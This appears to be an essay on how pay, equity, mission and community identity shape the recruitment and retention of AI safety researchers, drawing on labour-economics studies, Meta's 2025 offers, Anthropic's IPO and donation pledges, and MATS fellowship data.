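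Sorting also makes data on pay easy to misread. Among organisations with missions, those that pay the smallest bonuses should get the most effort, because they have the most committed staff. That doesn't mean cutting a bonus makes anyone work harder. In this model every worker does more for a larger bonus, because Besley and Ghatak take motivation as given, so bonuses can't crowd it out.

### The price of changing course

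When a mission lets an employer pay less, changing that mission can reduce the employer's return. If success is worth π to the employer, the most it can expect without a competing offer is (π + *t*)²/4. If staff care only about money, a new strategy that raises π from 1 to 1.2 increases the return from 0.25 to 0.36, so the employer will adopt it. But if the strategy also lowers the staff's *t* from 0.4 to 0.1, the return falls from 0.49 to about 0.42. The employer would have to raise the bonus from 0.3 to 0.55, and effort would still drop from 0.7 to 0.65.

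Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public agencies and charities often resist changes that seem to make financial sense. They expect the damage to fade as the organisation replaces its old staff with people who like the new mission. A frontier AI company that turned from safety towards products might therefore lose some early researchers and have to pay others more, but have little internal conflict again a few years later. That lack of conflict would be weak evidence that the company had kept to its purpose, because the people most likely to object would have left.

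Recruits who suspect that the leaders will drop the mission once everyone has joined will value it less and ask for more money. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this is one reason organisations choose non-profit status or appoint trustees to guard the mission. Arrangements such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could therefore make financial sense even to a founder who cared only about profit, provided recruits found them convincing.

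### How much pay people give up

Comparing the pay of people in attractive jobs with everyone else's is a bad way to measure how much pay people give up for such jobs (the compensating differential), because able people can often get both better pay and a more attractive job. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the several job offers that many postdoctoral biologists receive before they accept one. When two employers offer the same person different salaries, her ability can't explain the difference.

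Employers that gave scientists more room to do science, for instance by letting them publish, offered them less money. This held for jobs outside universities too. The pattern showed up among offers made to the same person, but a simple comparison between scientists would have missed it.

Stern's biologists probably accepted lower pay for intellectual satisfaction and reputation, which Lam calls "puzzle" and "ribbon", rather than for a mission. Part of the pay they gave up may also have been an investment in their careers, since publications help a scientist get her next job. An AI company that lets its safety researchers publish may therefore be able to hire them for less, even if its mission doesn't attract them.

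Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, came closer to testing concern for others. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, and analysed the answers of 434 workers. Each marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute task. A randomly chosen payment then determined who got the work, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Most had first read about the company's gifts to charity. They asked for 14.0 cents on average and the rest asked for 15.8 cents, but the difference was only marginally significant.

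The message had a much stronger effect on workers with perfect ratings from earlier jobs. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and the message cut that gap by about 6 cents. If the pattern held in AI research, a mission would save employers the most money on the people who are hardest to hire.

But the workers may not have been acting out of generosity. Those who took the charity programme as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for about 3 cents less, even after Burbano allowed for their other reactions to it. Whether the programme made them feel good had no clear relation to what they asked for. These survey results show only a correlation, but they suggest that workers may prefer a charitable company out of self-interest, because it seems less likely to cheat them.

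For her second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73.10, 44 per cent below the $130.59 average of the other applicants. A few very high bids widened the gap, which shrank from about $57 to between $28 and $33 when Burbano excluded extreme bids and allowed for differences between the applicants. The message also promised customers excellent service, so some applicants may have bid less because the company sounded well run.

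Neither group resembles AI researchers much. *Mission of the Company, Prosocial Attitudes and Job Preferences* (Non, Rohde and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It surveyed 1,498 master's students in science and engineering at Delft and Eindhoven, the two largest technical universities in the Netherlands. Each student completed five rankings of three hypothetical jobs. The jobs varied in features such as salary, workload, security and independence, and in the type of employer, which was a non-profit, a company that pursued only profit, or a company that also pursued either innovation or social responsibility and sustainability.

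On average, students would give up about €170 a month after tax to work for a company that cared about innovation, and €220 for one that cared about social responsibility. These amounts are roughly 9 and 11 per cent of starting salaries in the industry, which were around €2,000 a month. The students put a higher value on full independence in their work (€400 a month) and on working in a team drawn from several disciplines (€300).

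The survey also found the sorting that Besley and Ghatak predicted. More altruistic and less competitive students were more attracted to companies with a mission, as were women. Selfish and competitive students cared more about salary. Students with high grades were no less interested in a mission than the others, so a company that uses its mission to recruit needn't expect weaker applicants.

Two of the results seem particularly relevant to AI. Students preferred companies that combined profit with a mission over non-profits, which suggests that a frontier AI company with a convincing purpose might attract more recruits than a safety charity even if both paid the same. Students also valued innovation nearly as much as social responsibility. Capabilities research can offer a mission, such as curing diseases, so a researcher who takes a pay cut to join an AI company may be making a sincere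 sacrifice for something other than safety.

Non and colleagues asked students about hypothetical jobs, so the students could favour a mission without giving up any real pay. The researchers cite other work in which students' answers to such questions predicted the jobs they later took, in one case four years after graduation. But only 10 to 15 per cent of the students invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

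People who would accept lower pay don't always have to. UCLA Anderson Review's *Tech Workers Take Much Lower Pay to Ditch the Office* describes research in which American technology workers were willing to take 25.6 per cent less for a job they could do at least partly from home. Yet in a sample of technology jobs, the remote ones paid slightly more than identical jobs in an office. Something similar could happen in safety work. If an employer needs 50 researchers and can find only 20 who would take less for the sake of the mission, it has to pay enough to attract the other 30, and the first 20 will usually get the higher rate too. Good pay is therefore weak evidence that someone would not have done the job for less.

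### Whether high rewards attract the wrong people

Many people in mission-driven organisations worry that generous pay will attract applicants who care only about the money. In the earlier example, the small bonus kept such a worker away because he would end up with 0.045 rather than 0.125 elsewhere. If the employer adds a signing payment of more than 0.08, he will apply.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested whether emphasizing career prospects attracts less prosocial workers. During a national drive to recruit community health workers in Zambia, they varied the job advertisement so that some people read mainly about career prospects and others about serving the community. The career advertisement attracted less prosocial applicants on average, but only among the less talented. The additional strong applicants it attracted were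 more talented and just as prosocial, and they got the jobs.

They also did the jobs better. In an earlier version of the study, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) reported that health workers recruited with career incentives visited 29 per cent more households and held twice as many community meetings. The published article attributes a 25 per cent fall in child malnutrition to these workers. A likely explanation is that capable people have other choices, and even those who care about their neighbours may not apply for a job with no chance of advancement.

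Experiments elsewhere have found conflicting effects of pay itself. According to Non and colleagues, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that a higher advertised salary attracted more productive workers to public-sector jobs in Mexico. Deserranno varied the earnings information in advertisements for health workers in Uganda. Mentioning the highest possible earnings drew more applicants, but they were less prosocial, performed worse and left sooner.

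The difference between Zambia and Uganda may lie in the kind of reward. Career prospects benefit only people who stay, while high earnings from the start also attract those who plan to leave. The employer's ability to identify good applicants probably matters too, because poor applicants do little harm if they aren't hired. On this evidence, an AI safety organisation has little to gain from testing applicants' devotion by offering jobs without career prospects. The evidence is much less reassuring about offering very high pay to people whose motives the employer can't judge.

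### From health workers to AI researchers

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of the pay discount for AI safety or AI ethics jobs. The best way to make one would be to use Stern's method and compare the offers that the same researcher received for safety and capabilities jobs, including the value of any equity. Comparing average pay at two AI companies could miss even a large discount. A company that hires only people who believe in its mission may be able to pay each of them less, but it also has fewer candidates to choose from, which pushes pay up.

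The sums in the existing studies are too small to show how much pay AI researchers would give up for a mission. The Dutch students would give up €220 a month for a clear conscience. If that amount is fixed, it is trivial to a researcher choosing between offers worth millions. If it is a fixed share of pay, about 11 per cent, it comes to $110,000 a year on a package of $1 million. The survey can't show which is right, because the salaries in it ranged only from €1,800 to €2,200.

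Even within that narrow range, the students valued the second €200 less than the first. If the same is true at higher incomes, a researcher who is already rich can turn down a large sum without much hardship, so her refusal is weaker evidence of commitment than the size of the sum suggests.

A purely altruistic researcher might accept an extra $1 million for capabilities research and use it to pay several other people to work on safety, if she thought that they would do more good than she could and that her new job would do little harm. Besley and Ghatak point out that donating is a poor substitute for people who want to be personally involved, which is the warm-glow motive again. Very high pay may therefore tempt researchers who want the money for themselves and those who would give it all away, but not those who want to do the safety work themselves.

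A more serious difficulty is that the bonus and the mission in Besley and Ghatak's model reward the same success, while equity and mission in a frontier AI company may not. Equity pays off when the company prospers, but a safety researcher's best work may be a finding that delays a profitable product. Zambian health workers who hoped for promotion did not face this conflict, because they had no career reason to want more sick children. Suppose the researcher values producing such a finding at 0.4 for its own sake, but it would reduce the value of her shares by 0.3. By the model's logic, her effort would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and she would make no effort at all if her shares stood to lose more than 0.4.

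Results are also easier to check in public health than in AI safety. Ashraf and colleagues could count visits and measure malnutrition. An AI company can test whether an applicant writes good code, but it has no equally good test of whether she will report a problem her colleagues don't want to hear about. So a hiring process like the one that screened out the Zambian programme's worst applicants might let through a brilliant researcher who cares only about her shares. Meta's enormous offers to AI researchers and Anthropic's attempts to judge commitment in interviews are closer to the real problem than any of these experiments, though nobody assigned the offers at random.

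## Money and mission in hiring at frontier AI companies

In the summer of 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million to leave rival companies for its new "superintelligence" laboratory. Anyone who refused seemed to be giving up a fortune, and some of the rival companies attributed the refusals to their own missions.

### Who accepted and who refused

MacLellan (2025), in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*, reports that multiple sources confirmed the bonuses, along with annual pay packages at least as large. The biggest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Meta reportedly offered him $1.5 billion over at least six years, though it disputes the figure. Tulloch refused but joined Meta that October.

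Others accepted at once. Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* that at least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Amodei said that Meta had tried just as hard to recruit from Anthropic but hired far fewer people, and that some of his staff wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had left. Both men were competing for researchers, so they had good reason to say these things. MacLellan approached Tulloch and several others who had reportedly refused, but none would talk.

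Anthropic did not match Meta's offers. It assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate it. Amodei told an interviewer that an employee shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg threw a dart and hit their name. He thought Meta was trying to buy something that money can't buy, and he was confident that people were at Anthropic because they "truly believe in the mission".

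Anthropic's policy of not matching outside offers also made commercial sense. If it had matched one $100 million offer and then, in fairness, paid 100 equally good colleagues the same, it would have spent about $10 billion, a sixth of what the company was worth at the time. Matching offers also gives staff a reason to seek them. We can therefore infer little about the leaders' motives from the refusal, and any evidence about mission has to come from the people who stayed.

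### What a refusal cost

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto who had talked with some of these researchers, gave MacLellan two reasons why they had refused. Many owned equity in a young company and thought their stake might become worth more than Meta's offer. Others said they cared more about the mission, because their work could shape the future of civilisation, and Agrawal thought they meant it.

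Those who bet on Anthropic's equity did very well. The company was worth $61.5 billion when Meta made its offers, $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, at $83 a share, valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The table shows what happened to a stake worth $10 million in September 2025, ignoring dilution (the fall in each holder's percentage when a company issues new shares).

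| Date | Value of Anthropic | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $10 million |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $53 million |
| 18 November 2026, offering price | $1.5 trillion | $82 million |
| 19 November 2026, opening price | about $2 trillion | $109 million |
| 19 November 2026, close | $1.75 trillion | $96 million |
| 23 November 2026, close | about $1.58 trillion | $86 million |

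The November values include staff options and restricted shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives only $1.27 trillion for the first day's close, apparently because that figure excludes them. Anthropic also issued about 956 million new shares in the offering and 847 million to a charitable fund it owns, together about a tenth of the total. Dilution from these shares alone would cut the $86 million to about $78 million, and earlier funding rounds would cut it further.

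The people Meta approached in the summer of 2025 had even more to gain from staying, because Anthropic was worth so much less then. Suppose a researcher would have forfeited $10 million of shares by leaving. At the offering price, those shares would have been worth $244 million before dilution. If she had thought there was a 50% chance of this, and that the shares would otherwise be worthless, their expected value would have been $122 million, compared with Meta's $100 million, so she would have had a financial reason to refuse even if she didn't care about safety.

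Few people would have been that confident, and most would prefer a certain $100 million to a gamble with a slightly better average. A colleague with only $1 million at stake would have given up about $75 million by staying, even if everything went well. The calculation should also count only the shares a researcher would lose by leaving. Staff earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and generally keep vested shares when they leave. Someone whose shares had mostly vested could have taken Meta's money and still profited from Anthropic's rise, so her refusal would be much better evidence that the mission motivated her. Outsiders don't know how much stock any of these people held.

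Belief in a company's mission is also hard to separate from belief in its equity, because both can come from expecting AI to transform the world. A researcher with that expectation has reason to think that her work matters and that her shares will rise sharply in value.

Other loyalties may have kept people in place. About 20 employees followed Murati from OpenAI to her start-up, and former colleagues praised her lack of ego. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at Berkeley, told MacLellan that culture never makes up for poor pay, but that competitive pay leaves people free to think about where they fit. This seems a sensible reading of the refusals, since most of the people who turned Meta down were already well paid and many expected to become rich.

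### Salaries and shares

In August 2026, Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). By November, the range for such roles was $350,000 to $850,000, according to *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* (The Free Press Journal). There seems to be no sound comparison of safety pay at companies with safety pay at non-profits or government institutes.

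Equity would be a larger part of such a comparison than salary. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth a combined $232 billion at the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, or 110 years of salary at $400,000 a year.

Individual holdings vary widely around the average, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how much. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, calculated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra suggested that roughly 2,800 current and former employees might hold at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company valuation.

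A safety researcher who chose a government institute over Anthropic in 2023 may have missed out on tens of millions of dollars. She couldn't have known that sum when she chose, so it doesn't show her motive. The amount she expected to give up is better evidence, and it was probably far smaller.

### Who stayed

The investor SignalFire published figures in 2025 that seem to support Amodei's account. Burleigh reports that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse.

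Investors usually compile such figures from public career profiles, which people may update late or not at all. The retention rates also depend on when each company hired. If a quarter of recruits leave each year, a company that hired everyone two years ago has kept 56 per cent, while one that hired everyone six months ago has kept 87 per cent. Anthropic was growing very fast, so its rate may overstate how well it keeps staff.

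The switching figure is open to a similar doubt. If it compares the number of people who moved in each direction, the larger company will tend to lose more because it has more people. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, eight moves to Anthropic for every move back would mean that an OpenAI engineer was less than three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

Even if the retention figures are accurate, they aren't evidence that mission keeps staff more than money does. Anthropic's equity was rising fast, which would also keep staff who cared only about money. Google DeepMind retained almost as many people without start-up shares of its own, so a company can evidently keep researchers without Anthropic's particular mission or the prospect of such a windfall.

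### Asking candidates about money

Anthropic tries to find out what its applicants want. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop*. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests the questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them.

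Anthropic has held culture interviews since it began, according to its president, Daniela Amodei. The question about the stock seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that it hadn't always been part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for discussing employers, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

By 2026 anyone could look the question up, and some candidates were paying thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants care about the mission. While the question is unfamiliar, 54 of them answer it convincingly, and so do 12 of the other 40. Of the 66 who pass, 82 per cent care about the mission. Once everyone can rehearse, perhaps 32 of the other 40 pass as well, and the share falls to 63 per cent (54 of 86), only slightly better than the 60 per cent the company would get without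 asking. Any screening question helps only as long as the wrong applicants find it harder to answer than the right ones do.

The question could work against honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted to not being happy with a stock price of zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". But a person can hate losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss. An interviewer who wants to hear that the money doesn't matter will favour people who are unusually selfless or unusually good at interviews.

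Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is probably a better question because, although they can rehearse an answer to it too, it concerns something they did, so the interviewer can press for details and perhaps check them. The question about the stock may still do some good by warning recruits what the company might ask them to accept. Some who most want the money may look elsewhere, and those who join will find it harder to complain later.

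Anthropic's refusal to negotiate offers might also discourage people who care mainly about pay. In 2025, when Meta was paying far more, accepting a fixed offer from Anthropic could be a real sacrifice. The sacrifice was much smaller in 2026, when the offer included shares in a company that investors expected to list at well over $1 trillion. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the shares work like a signing payment large enough to attract people with no interest in the mission.

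Dario Amodei seems to have the same worry. Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its staff joined when it was already a valuable company.

However, the largest fortunes often belong to people who joined when Anthropic was a small research company with uncertain prospects, rather than to newer employees. Staff who received options up to 2023 could buy shares for 52 cents on average, according to IBTimes Australia, and those shares sold for $83 at the listing. The early employees' wealth is weak evidence of why they joined, but it could still affect what they now find convenient to believe.

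### Pledges to give it away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offering price. Amodei has written that he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and that rich people have an obligation to help prevent it. But in its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes notes that the pledges have no legal force and that the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much or to whom.

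If the founders keep their pledges, they will still have about $28 billion at the offering price, or $4 billion each. They will also still control the company. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, they jointly own a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and each can sell or give away 98 per cent of their other stock without losing a say in how those votes are cast. The pledges are therefore some evidence that the founders don't want the money for themselves, but not that they don't want power.

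Each founder also planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $250 million. They probably did, because existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares in all, almost exactly seven times that number.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a spokesperson for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, said the couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The transfer is stronger evidence than a promise because they can no longer simply change their minds and keep the money.

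About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* describes the terms. People hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each pledged. An early employee with $40 million of vested shares could pledge $20 million, and charities would eventually receive $80 million.

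With the match, each dollar that reaches a charity costs an early employee only 25 cents. She still ends up with fewer shares than if she had pledged nothing, so someone who cared only about money would have no reason to take part. Half the staff joined, which is decent evidence that many of them also want something else, whether to help others or to look generous in a company where giving is common.

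TechCrunch estimated, according to Canelakes, that staff pledged $23 billion and that the company's match was about $53 billion. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from people hired before the May 2024 cut-off. The $23 billion is about 9 per cent of the value of all staff equity at the same share price, though much of that equity had not yet vested and so didn't qualify.

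Donors who give their shares to charity still face a conflict between safety and the share price, and wanting to save lives may give them an unselfish reason to resist slowing down. Suppose a founder plans to spend $16 billion of stock on vaccines, and delaying a new model would cut the share price by 10 per cent. The delay would cost his charities $1.6 billion, and he might mind that more than losing the money himself. Anthropic's charitable fund, like the OpenAI Foundation, also has more to give if the company prospers. It began with 5 per cent of the company, and the board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the company's value rises by half.

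### Once staff could sell

Employees can reveal more about their motives once they can sell their shares. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, to sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives the total as $4.66 billion and notes that this doesn't show what any individual received. Someone who sold 100,000 shares would have received $2.6 million, and by 23 November the same shares would have been worth $8.8 million. But that person might have sold to buy a house, to fund a charity or to avoid the risk of keeping all their savings in one company.

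The November listing gave more people the opportunity, though a limited one at first. Eligible staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. It is unclear how many sold shares on the first day.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked whether staff would now leave, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* quoted Andrew Benson, the head of Hill, as saying that very few had left so far and that employees understood what they might give up by going. At the end of September, staff options had gained $119 billion on paper, of which $46 billion had not vested. Employees with this much money at stake would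 probably stay whatever they thought of the mission.

Departures after spring 2027 will be easier to interpret if we know where people go and how much money they give up. Someone who retires once her shares have vested was probably working at least partly for the money. Someone who leaves for a safety non-profit while she still has much unvested stock is making a real sacrifice, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do when he left OpenAI. The same move is weaker evidence of commitment to the mission if she has already sold $20 million of shares. Staying on after becoming rich is also ambiguous, since many researchers enjoy the work.

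Gifts beyond the limits of the matching scheme would be more informative about motives than matched ones. So would gifts that have reached charities, because money can sit for years in a donor-advised fund, a charitable giving account with no annual payout requirement. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

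The interview question about the stock may also be tested in practice. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board, both described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), will make it hard for new stockholders to overrule him. Employees could still put pressure on the company by threatening to leave. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10 per cent from the offering price, they would lose about $23 billion on paper, or $4.4 million each on average.

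## How communities recruit and keep safety researchers

Money and mission help explain why safety researchers choose one job over another, but most people enter the field with the help of a community. They read a book, join a student group or web forum, and perhaps spend a summer on a training programme. Along the way they gain friends, a mentor and an idea of what someone like them ought to be doing.

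### Identity as a motive

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, put a person's sense of self into an economic model. Economists usually assume that her utility depends on her own actions and other people's. Akerlof and Kranton add a term, *I*, for identity:

*U* = *U*(*a*, *a*′, *I*)

Here *a* is what she does and *a*′ is what others do. *I* depends on the social categories she belongs to, their status, how closely she resembles the ideal member, and whether she and others behave as the categories prescribe. She gains when she acts as a member of her group should and loses when she doesn't.

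Suppose a programmer values a capabilities job at 5 and a safety job at 3, counting pay and everything else she likes about the work, so she takes the capabilities job. If she later comes to think of herself as a safety researcher, the safety job gains 1 because it fits how she sees herself, and the capabilities job loses 2 because it feels like a betrayal. The safety job is now worth 4 to her and the capabilities job 3, so she switches, although neither employer has changed its pay. To win her back, the capabilities employer would have to raise its offer from 5 to more than 6, before subtracting the 2.

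In Besley and Ghatak's model of mission, a committed worker is rewarded only if the project succeeds, whereas a researcher motivated by identity is rewarded by doing what safety researchers do, even if the project fails. The second kind of reward is close to warm glow, except that the group helps decide which acts produce it. Akerlof and Kranton point out that graduates give to their own university rather than to whichever charity would do the most with the money. Safety researchers may likewise prefer the work their friends admire to the work that would help most.

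Other people's actions can also affect a person's sense of identity. Akerlof and Kranton cite a study of a power plant where male coal handlers harassed a woman who did the same job, apparently because her presence made them feel less like men. Similarly, when a safety researcher moves to a capabilities team, her old colleagues may take it personally, and their reaction may deter others from leaving. But in Akerlof and Kranton's model, people follow their group's rules mostly to protect their self-image, so breaking one hurts even if nobody finds out.

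Anyone who can change what a group expects of its members can therefore change how those members act without paying them. For example, suppose respected figures persuaded the programmer that a good safety researcher joins a frontier AI company and influences it from within. The capabilities job would then gain 1 instead of losing 2. It would be worth 6 to her, compared with 4 for the safety job, so she would take it and still feel like a safety researcher.

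Group loyalty also forms easily. In experiments that Akerlof and Kranton describe, people given meaningless labels such as "odd" and "even" favoured others with the same label, even when their choices were anonymous and brought them no benefit. According to the reference entry *Identity economics*, the two economists argued in 2005 that workers' ideals of how to do their jobs can motivate them where pay works badly. Safety research fits that description because employers can't easily measure good work, which makes it hard to reward.

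### From reader to researcher

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues study how the AI safety field recruits and keeps researchers. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk, according to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Four activities hold the community together: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

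Career advice and forums give newcomers a reason to join the field and introduce them to others in it. Many prominent researchers trace their decision to join back to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Many alignment researchers still discuss their work on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in improving their reasoning. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, so even professional alignment researchers don't qualify automatically.

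Forecasting makes safety work feel urgent. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes predictions of what AI will be able to do, and by when, as a common feature of safety research. People who think a dangerous technology is ten years away may change careers, whereas they could leave the problem to later generations if they believed it was a century away.

Newcomers learn to do research by writing papers, and the papers show others that they can do it. Prize competitions offer money and a chance of recognition to people with no credentials, and entrants also learn which questions the funders care about. In 2021 the field still had no independent conference, so a newcomer's reputation depended heavily on what the people around her thought of her posts and papers.

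Those people admire fairly specific traits. *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* complains that the surrounding culture rewards intellectual rigour, moral scrupulosity and solitary technical brilliance more than building organisations and coordinating people. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, the traits it rewards most describe the group's ideal member. A good manager may feel that she fits this ideal badly, even if the field has plenty of theorists and lacks managers.

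Recruiting can also become a substitute for research. *Now What?*, in a criticism from inside the community, uses the phrase "doubled my impact" to describe how someone may feel after bringing two others into the field. But if everyone reasons this way, the work they were recruited for doesn't get done.

### Training fellowships

A fellowship can give people a reason to work on safety, the skills to do it, friends in the field and a job, all in one summer. The best known is MATS, whose fellows work with an experienced mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. The stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, much less than many of them could earn as engineers. But the mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the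 UK's AI Security Institute and other places where fellows might want to work, so accepting lower pay is partly an investment in their careers.

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026, according to MATS. Applicants explained their motivation in the first round, but MATS ranked those on the empirical track by a score weighted 50 per cent for research skills, 35 per cent for technical execution and 15 per cent for soft skills, with no separate weight for motivation. This is quite different from Anthropic's culture interviews. It may be wise, because people can easily practise sounding committed, but it also makes a place on the programme better evidence of ability than of concern about AI.

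Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Applying was some evidence of conviction when AI safety was obscure, but the field now leads to well-paid jobs and has an admission rate close to Harvard's, so ambitious people have reason to apply whatever they think about AI risk.

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded active start-ups in the field. That is high retention, but "AI safety" covers very different employers. A 2025 alumni survey drew 123 replies, probably from the more successful and engaged alumni. In its results table, most respondents in each cohort work at a safety organisation and at least half work at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap. The accompanying text gives lower figures for safety organisations. The exact shares are therefore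 not very reliable, but frontier companies are clearly a common destination.

Three alumni who replied to an earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, classified their work as capabilities work. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was helping safety start-ups at an incubator. Someone else in any of these jobs might have classified it differently, because people can reasonably disagree about whether building a careful company's next model is safety work.

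Respondents to the 2025 survey also said how MATS had helped them. They mentioned greater skill most often (32 times), but also a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three make up about 60 per cent of all mentions, and MATS concludes that alumni value connections and credentials more than training. These figures do not show how many people the programme moved into safety work, because applicants good enough to win a place could often have found a job in the field anyway.

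### What safety researchers say moves them

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the results of personality and values questionnaires given to about 125 alignment researchers. They scored high on compassion as a moral value and low on respect for tradition. More than 70 per cent were very patient, preferring larger payments later to smaller ones now. Respondents were also more open, conscientious, extraverted and prone to negative emotion than the general population.

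The evidence that unusually compassionate, far-sighted people go into alignment is weaker than it looks. The traits on which alignment researchers clearly exceeded the general population did not include agreeableness, which covers compassion. Willingness to wait for a bigger payment is weak evidence of concern for future generations, because a person may simply not need the money this month. Berg and his co-authors also found nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong and rewarded them with $40 donations, mostly to safety organisations and programmes, a reward that would have appealed most to people who already wanted to help the cause.

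The survey's more revealing finding is that researchers misjudged what their colleagues believe. Most disagreed that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive, but they expected the community to say that they are. They also overestimated how much the community values intelligence, by a factor of about two and a half. In the identity model, the rule that matters is the one a person believes her group has. If these answers are typical, some researchers may be turning down jobs to follow a rule that most of their colleagues don't hold.

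Safety researchers who discuss their feelings online give more mixed accounts. One, half joking, put his motivation at 50 per cent status, 45 per cent intellectual curiosity and 5 per cent concern about the consequences. He said that when he loses heart, he thinks about what is at stake and about the important people he respects who tell him the work matters. An advocate who had moved from global health and animal welfare wrote that AI safety revived her childhood wish to save the world, and that it could protect her own family as well as strangers.

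Self-preservation probably motivates safety researchers less than it seems to. Suppose a researcher's whole career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If she values her own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $1 to her, although it saves 800 lives on average across 8 billion people. Fear for herself and her family might make her worry about AI, but given these numbers, she would give up a large salary only if she cared about strangers, enjoyed the work or wanted her friends' approval.

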